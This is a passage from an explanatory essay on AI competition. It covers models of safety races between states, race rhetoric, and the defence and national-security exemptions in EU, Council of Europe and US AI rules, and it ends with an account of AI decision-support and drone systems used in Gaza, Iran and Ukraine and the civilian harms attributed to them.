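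In the model, "safety" means avoiding a disaster that would also hurt the winner, and teams take precautions only for that reason. A company with biased hiring software mostly harms other people. The model was not built to study civilian concerns, but it suggests that racers would probably cut work on concerns such as fairness before work on safety, unless courts, customers or voters punished unfairness.

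### When better safety knowledge does not lower risk

The teams in that model have to race at once, while real governments can wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that have this choice. Each state's knowledge of a risky technology starts at a low level and may rise over time to a third level, at which the technology is safe and always works. Before then, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or in some cases use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. Both would rather lose the contest than suffer a disaster.

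Making the powerful version safer may not help, because people often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. In one of the worked examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and each use of the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | While one state is ahead | If the other catches up |
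|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait | Both use the weaker version |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits | Both use the most powerful version |
| Below about 17% | Both use the most powerful version they can build | Both use the most powerful version |

Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would make each use safer, but it would also lead both states to stop waiting. A weapon with a 16% risk that both states use can easily be more dangerous than one with a 21% risk that neither uses. Once both are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements do lower the overall risk. Safety research also helps more reliably when the states are bitter enemies, because they would have used the dangerous version anyway.

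Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They observe that major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial advances in safety might convince governments that the weapons are good enough. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings can reduce the risk substantially. This advice is uncomfortable because nobody can observe that threshold in a real rivalry. The figures of 17% and 20% come from invented values, and Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

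Armstrong and colleagues find that an even race between teams that know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous kind, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that it can be safer than a race in which one state is behind. A trailing state that hates to lose will gamble on immature technology if it has a reasonable chance of winning with it, and the leader may take more risks in response. If the trailing state catches up, it can compete with a version of the technology it understands better. A state too far behind to win is usually harmless until it begins to catch up. It is therefore hard to say in general whether slowing a rival, as the American chip controls of 2022 were meant to do, makes a race safer. In both models, however, more enmity never lowers the risk.

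### When talk of a race helps to cause one

Politicians and companies can raise enmity by what they say. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They worried that corners could be cut on safety and governance and that conflict could become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their argument and warns that people who believe they are in a race may treat ethical considerations as obstacles to remove.

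The formula for the leader's safety level shows how this could happen even if the rival did nothing. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead but alarming speeches convince it that its lead is only 0.1. At an enmity of 0.5, it would lower its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%. If the speeches also raised enmity, the leader would lower its safety level further.

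If a government declares that a rival is racing, and therefore loosens its own rules and spends more, the rival may respond by doing the same, which makes the claim true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a series of essays from a Cambridge University project that make this argument. The contributors think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself and narrow political choices.

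There is good evidence for the first part of this sequence, in which people cite a rival to argue against rules or for money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch for government funding. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". These cases show that people used race claims against civilian privacy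 and safety rules, but not that the claims decided the outcome.

There is much less evidence that such talk changes what China does. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but might feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. Both sources draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so they are not independent evidence. The effect of speeches would also be hard to separate from that of export controls, which gave China a practical reason to build its own chips whatever American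 officials said.

Keeping quiet about a real rival can also be harmful, as Jervis's example of Britain in the 1930s shows. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) calls China and Russia very real threats, but warns that earlier fears of a race, especially in nuclear weapons, were sometimes overblown and expensive. It borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's idea of "suboptimal arming", a build-up poorly matched to the dangers a state faces. A government can avoid that mistake by checking what a rival is building before announcing a race.

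### How far the assumptions hold

In both safety models, one side wins and the other loses for good. This assumption looks doubtful for commercial AI. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor, in which the most-used model changed nearly every month. If losing means a few months in second place, it does little harm, and the leader has less reason to cut its precautions.

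Military power may be different, because a state could do lasting damage during a short lead. Rendall and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could locate an adversary's nuclear submarines or block its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others expect espionage to eliminate any lead.

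The models also assume that everyone wants the same prize. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, instead saw many competitions, including those for researchers, business uses, emerging markets and military applications. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Two states that want different things can both get them, so in the model enmity is near 0 and both take full precautions. However, a government that misreads its rival's aims will act as if enmity were high.

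Neither model allows for an enforceable agreement, which is a more serious omission. In the two-team example, a promise of full safety would raise the expected payoffs from 0.4 and 0.2 to 1 and 0.5, but the follower could still cheat and expect almost 0.8. Suppose inspectors caught cheating with probability p, after which the two teams went back to racing and the follower could expect 0.2. Cheating would then be worth 0.8 − 0.6p to the follower. On these figures, if inspectors caught more than half of all violations, cheating would be worth less than the 0.5 the follower could expect from complying.

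Inspecting AI may be harder than inspecting missiles, though. Rendall and colleagues consider verification a key issue for any limit on superintelligence, and doubt that limits could last once better algorithms let people build it on widely available hardware. Inspectors might also reveal how close the rivals are, which would make the race more dangerous if the agreement then collapsed. Ideally, inspectors would check precautions without disclosing capabilities.

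*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, explores a self-enforcing bargain. The laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so each has a reason to keep its word. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

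The later models, unlike Richardson's equations, include fear of a shared disaster, which limits how far rivals will cut their precautions. Enmity in these models measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so it falls if the rivals come to fear disaster more, even if they like each other no better. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the two-team example, the leader's safety level would double to 0.8. Scientific evidence about the dangers could therefore make a race safer without a treaty, provided both sides believed it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

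Fear of the rival can also be stronger than fear of the technology. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this the "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that an AI system is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The United States had pursued the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one, and it went ahead with the test two months after Germany had surrendered.

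## Laws and summits that left defence out, 2023–2024

Governments set different rules for different parts of the state, whereas the models assume that each state makes a single choice about caution. In 2024 the European Union, the Council of Europe and the White House adopted some of the first binding rules on AI. The rules were meant to protect people's rights but largely excluded defence and national security. Only the White House wrote separate AI rules for the uses it had excluded.

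### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. The declaration mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but the summit concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The signatories warned that these could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused or lost control of them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. These dangers are also security concerns, but the declaration did not address how armed forces should use AI.

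More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They objected that it was a closed event dominated by speculation about distant dangers and by the companies that built the models. They said it marginalised people AI was already harming, such as workers fired by an algorithm or borrowers unfairly profiled by software.

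The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it was not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm cost an elderly man his health cover. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) notes that she also announced draft rules that week to protect people's rights when federal agencies use AI. The summit's focus on catastrophe did not stop work on civilian safeguards, at least in the United States.

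At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of severe risk would stop them from developing or releasing a model. The promises were voluntary, and the companies set no such limit for discrimination or lost jobs.

Both the defence and civilian agendas drew on these meetings. The Council of Europe (2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired its human rights treaty on AI. *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, describes the memorandum as building on progress made at both summits.

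### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) kept the 2021 draft's basic design, which combined bans with duties for high-risk systems. It also requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to be identified as AI. The three subparagraphs of Article 2(3) exempt military and security uses from all these rules.

The first provides that the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. This mostly restates the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

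The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "in so far" and "exclusively" narrow the exemption, so the Act still covers a system that an army shares with the police when the police use it. But the exemption applies "with or without modification", so an army can use an ordinary commercial product without being subject to the Act. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it includes private contractors.

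The third subparagraph covers AI systems that have not been placed on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for these purposes. For example, a defence ministry might receive analysis from an AI system that an ally runs abroad.

Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons for the exclusions. It describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for defence, and cites member states' sole responsibility for national security and the operational needs of their services. It also covers changes of use, so a police force that takes over a military system, for example, has to bring it into line with the Act.

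In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the second subparagraph conflicts with rulings of the EU's highest court. In a 2020 case on the retention of phone and internet records, the court held that a national security measure falls outside EU law only when the state carries it out entirely by itself. If a government makes private companies do part of the work, EU law applies. An exemption that includes contractors goes further than that, and a future ruling could narrow it.

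### One face-recognition system, three buyers

A company might sell the same face-recognition software to a city police force, a border agency and an intelligence service. The software can look for faces from a watchlist in live video or search recorded footage. Because two of the buyers are civilian authorities, the company has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality, record-keeping and accuracy, but the buyers' own duties differ greatly.

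| Use or duty | City police | Border agency | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in a public square | Illegal, with exceptions for some victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks and suspects in listed serious crimes | Same rule when it enforces criminal law, but the ban does not cover border checkpoints | No rule |
| Searching recorded footage for a known suspect | Must request approval from a judge or other authority within 48 hours | Same rule when it enforces criminal law | No rule |
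| Assessing the effect on rights before first use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Having two trained people confirm each match | Yes, unless the law treats this as disproportionate | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| Registering the use in an EU database | Yes, in a section closed to the public | Yes, in a section closed to the public | No |

Police can use live identification only if national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves each use. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The ban on other live uses took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the European Union (2026) has since postponed them to December 2027.

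The border agency faces fewer restrictions at a checkpoint than the police do in a public square. Comparing travellers only with their own passport photographs counts as verification, so the high-risk rules do not apply. Under the Act as adopted, AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases also had until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027.

The intelligence service has no duties under the Act while it uses the software only for national security. It must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights, and Vogiatzoglou notes that EU data protection law applies if the images came from a private company or the police. If the service runs the software for detectives investigating a burglary, the use is no longer exclusively for national security and the Act applies. It is less clear whether the Act applies when the service runs its own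 search and passes a name to the police, because a detective who only receives the name may not count as a user of the system.

The Act's protections are also weaker for the security uses it does cover. Samuel King of CIVICUS, in IPS's *AI Governance* (2025), notes that the Act bans emotion recognition software in schools and workplaces but permits it in law enforcement and immigration control. Most residents deal more with police and border officers than with intelligence agencies, so these exceptions may affect more people than Article 2(3) does.

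In 2025 Hungary banned Pride events and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Prabu and Wisniak think this may breach the EU AI Act's ban on live identification. Hungary had not claimed the national security exemption when they wrote, but they fear that a government in its position could easily do so.

### Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that also involved the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel.

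Article 3(1) requires governments to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures".

Under Article 3(2), a government is "not required" to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" is a looser test than the EU's "exclusively", and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a blanket exemption. However, governments need not use the exemption. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, exempt activities must still comply with international law, so any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The convention also still covers dual-use systems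 when they are used for purposes other than national security, and ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

Article 3(3) exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit, so they could not have regulated armies even if no government had been worried about a rival's AI. This is strong evidence that civilian and defence rules are made separately. The UN also divides its work on AI into military and non-military talks.

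The same reasoning does not cover Article 3(2). Vogiatzoglou finds that provision particularly hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, has no general exemption for national security.

### Two American memoranda

In the United States, separate documents set the rules for civilian and security uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies run, issued the civilian rules in March 2024. Its memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the risks, test each system in realistic conditions, look for discrimination and, where practicable, let people appeal to a human. World Privacy Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S.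 governance for Federal Agency use* explains that agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024. Friedler and Selbst trace many of the practices to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so principles that were voluntary in 2022 became binding on most of the federal government.

The memorandum did not cover AI that formed part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes intelligence systems, weapons and military command networks. The exemption depended on the system rather than the agency, so the Pentagon's payroll software remained covered. The Pentagon had to release totals for its AI uses, but not a list of individual uses. During the public consultation, some people objected that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial security purpose (OMB, 2024). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the final rules as a first step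 but complained that harmful uses by national security agencies remained "largely unchecked".

The second document, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for, followed seven months later. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed agencies to adopt AI faster for national security and to protect civil liberties while doing so. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), also from the White House, set out the rules. Every federal use of AI was to come under either the framework or the OMB memorandum.

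The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or race from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. For "high-impact" uses, including real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, agencies had to weigh benefits against risks, test the system, look for harmful bias and train its operators. The Pentagon's existing directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

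Many of these practices brought standards from the civilian rules into security work. But the framework's minimum practices for high-impact AI did not include notifying the people affected or hearing their appeals. Agencies could also keep parts of their lists of restricted uses classified. Neither document gave the public rights enforceable in court.

### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and three days later he ordered a revision of the OMB memorandum. OMB published the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst found more continuity than they expected. The new memorandum merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one "high-impact" category, but it still required minimum practices and required agencies to stop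 using systems that did not meet them. It dropped explicit discussion of equity and gave less weight to bias. It also removed voting infrastructure and many educational uses from the list of systems that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she has some reason to look for continuity, but anyone can compare the two texts.

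The security rules lasted until 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump's memorandum blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed AI adoption, and it pointed to competitors' progress. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also complained of "ideological mandates".

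The new memorandum bars security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. These bans are much less specific than those of 2024, and banning surveillance that is already unlawful adds little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for national security systems, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

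The civilian memorandum therefore survived the change of president better than the security memorandum did. It lost mainly its provisions on equity and bias, more because the administration was hostile to those ideas than because of military competition. Rivalry with other countries was a more direct reason for abolishing the safeguards inside the security agencies.

### The arguments over exemptions

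The legal case for exemptions is that governments never gave the EU control of their armies or spies. A law that claimed that control would probably have failed in the Council or in court. This argument is very strong for defence but weaker for national security, because a government cannot escape EU law just by using the term. The EU court has required a "genuine and present or foreseeable" threat before a state can order companies to retain everyone's communications data. It is still unclear how far such rulings extend to AI.

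Defenders also argue that the law of war already applies. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters whether or not they use AI, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check the legality of new weapons. But the law of war governs armed conflict, so it barely applies to a domestic watchlist in peacetime. Human rights law covers the watchlist, though usually after the harm and only if the victim finds out. Much of the AI Act's value lies in duties that apply before anyone uses a system.

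Secrecy is a more practical concern, because a public register of an intelligence service's software could reveal to the service's targets what the software can detect. However, the Act already lets the police register their systems in a closed section, and the American framework allowed classified lists. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason for having no oversight, since oversight can be confidential.

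Critics worry most about dual-use systems, because a government can say that a system's purpose is national security and outsiders may be unable to check. Prabu and Wisniak give two examples from welfare. Spain refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, partly on national security grounds. The Spanish Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered access. Serbia also cited national security when it denied its equality commissioner access to a social benefits algorithm. Neither case is an abuse of Article 2(3), since both programs predate the Act and Serbia is not in the EU, but they show that officials have stretched the term "national security" to cover welfare software.

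Vogiatzoglou replies that the exemption may matter less in practice than on paper, because intelligence services depend on commercial suppliers, who might not find it profitable to build a separate version of a product that does not comply with the Act. This is plausible for software design, but not for impact assessments or judicial approval. Those duties fall on the buyer, and an intelligence service can ignore them even if the product complies fully.

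The lack of substitute oversight is the hardest objection to answer. The Act does not require member states to create AI rules for the uses it exempts, and parliaments and courts supervise intelligence services more closely in some countries than in others. The American framework showed that a government could write such rules without publishing its secrets, but also that rules based on a president's memorandum offer little protection once another president takes office.

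### Crowding out or the price of passing

Scholars had already observed that states increasingly pursue security by regulating companies instead of acting directly. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Mügge argued that security was also becoming a purpose of rules that had been mainly about commerce. He used the EU's plans for AI to ask whether the technology's military implications were so important that governments should regulate all of it in that light, and whether the alliance with the United States should override Europe's wish for its own approach. He described the contest over these questions as undecided.

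Mügge finished the article in 2022, before negotiators settled the Act, which did not become a security law. It kept its duties on software for hiring, credit and education, and security concerns mostly affected its scope and the exceptions for police and border agencies. People still disagree about whether security had too much or too little influence. Chander and Gürses (2024), in *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, see the EU's wider digital programme as serving the military, the police and migration control. *Injecting Security into European Tech Policy*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, instead criticises Europe for regulation that could threaten American interests and urges closer alignment against Russia and China.

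Whether the exemptions crowded out civilian protection depends on what would have passed without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* calls such exclusions necessary to satisfy many nations. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly attributes the treaty's scope to the setting in which governments negotiated it. Article 3(1) supports this view. It gives governments a choice over how to treat private companies, which weakened the treaty for reasons unrelated to defence and suggests that negotiators were making concessions wherever they needed agreement.

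The history of the EU Act is more ambiguous. The Commission's 2021 draft exempted only military systems, and member states later added national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that an early version left basic points unclear, such as whether the military exemption covered peacekeeping. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that kept the narrower military exemption, but the final deal that December also exempted national security. Parliament was evidently willing to pass a law without the wider exemption, but nobody can know whether enough governments would have accepted one.

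The Act almost certainly could not have passed without some exemption, and leaving out defence denied civilians little protection that the EU could have given them. But member states won a broader exemption than the treaties required, above all by extending it to private contractors, and this probably weakened civilian protection somewhat. Growing military competition in AI was probably not the main cause. Member states had been resisting the EU court over surveillance for years, and in 2021 they sought an almost identical clause in a proposed electronic privacy law that was not about AI.

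## AI in targeting, drones and simulated crises, 2022–2026

Armed forces were using AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran while European and American lawmakers were exempting military AI from their civilian rules. The software that has drawn the most criticism belongs to a class called decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action for a person to approve. American policy still requires people to select all targets, so civilians' safety depends heavily on how thoroughly those people can check the proposals.

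### From sensor data to a proposed target

The best-documented of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon after Google left Project Maven. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system takes in data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into it. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each one on the operator's screen. The software places these detections on a single map with other intelligence, and an analyst checks the labels. If the operator selects an object as a target, an algorithm uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit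 it. The operator can then order the attack and watch its effects on the same screen.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the longer human process that this software serves. Intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. Specialists match targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike. Planners then turn the database into a war plan and orders for individual units. A mistake can therefore enter this process months before a strike.

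In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had brought a tenfold gain in speed, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had since added a fivefold gain.

Such speed can leave people little time to review each target before approving it. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had to approve 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 5,000 targets, each would get less than three. The real figures are not public, and planners review many targets before a war starts, but the time per target shrinks unless the staff grows with the list. Reviewers also tend to trust a system that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. If nine in ten suggestions are correct,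 an officer who approves them all will usually be right and may see little reason to look harder. Even a careful officer can miss an error if the screen shows only the faulty record that the software used.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described how Israel had used such systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Their sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings to bomb. The Conversation recounts that a third, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family.

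The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, a figure The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) singled out as especially disturbing. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

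The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to make kill lists, according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024). The IDF said the software's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF also rejected "outright" the charge that the tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It added that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

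The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software can be officially advisory while tired officers accept nearly everything it proposes. The officers also said that the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If that is true, commanders caused much of the harm by setting this limit, and that harm would have occurred even if Lavender had made no errors.

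### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

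Journalists disagreed about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed to Maven's targeting work. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude embedded, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Defense One likewise describes Claude as an interface that helps an operator use Maven's other parts, several of which are older than any language model. According to the Brennan Center, the military had also reportedly used Claude in its January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By the time of the Iran war, the Pentagon was in a contract dispute with Anthropic and wanted to replace the model. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026)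 how Maven had performed.

On the first day of the war, an American missile destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts go as high as 175. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, but it was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. An analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times found that the analyst's note did not reach the people who needed it because computer systems had not been connected.

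Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agreed. In October, however, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays that report and a UN mission's finding that there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Both explanations may be right. People left the school listed as a military building, and software that draws on such records would quickly pass the mistake to officers who had little reason to doubt it.

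Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was still investigating and that American forces "never target civilians". Central Command would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a part. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked the school, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting checks and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, as The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports. This is a sensible response to out-of-date records, because software can compare old and new satellite images and detect a new wall or entrance. However, officers would then be relying on one program to catch another's mistakes.

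By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets on their list, but the speed of the strikes had not won the war. Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI often runs on the weapon itself. Pilots steer small attack drones by video and radio, and Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks it and steers towards it even after the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would reduce the average number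 of drones needed to destroy one vehicle from between six and seven to between one and two.

These drones are not autonomous weapons as long as a person picks the target, but autonomous weapons would need much of the same software. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had already carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator, but outsiders could not confirm this.

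Ukrainian officials have promoted the technology. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were the logical next step. After Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its security service said that AI had guided some of the drones when they lost their signal. Some weapons developers are more cautious. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that one Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

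Much of this development comes from necessity. Each side jams the other's radio links, so each has a reason to build drones that can operate without them. An army that waited for an international agreement on autonomy would lose more soldiers in the meantime.

### Precision and its critics

The war in Ukraine provides the strongest military argument for AI, which is that it puts fewer soldiers at risk. Defence against drone swarms is nearly as strong an argument, because a crew under attack from 100 drones has no time to approve each shot. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980. These guns mostly shoot at machines, so they raise fewer moral problems than software that lists people as targets.

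The claim of greater precision has much weaker support. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But in 2024 Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers in one American corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then, but nobody outside the military can check this.

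*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, makes a rare comparison of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
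|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. AI may have had little to do with either increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which attacks used AI. The figures do not show that Maven killed civilians or support the claim that it spared them.

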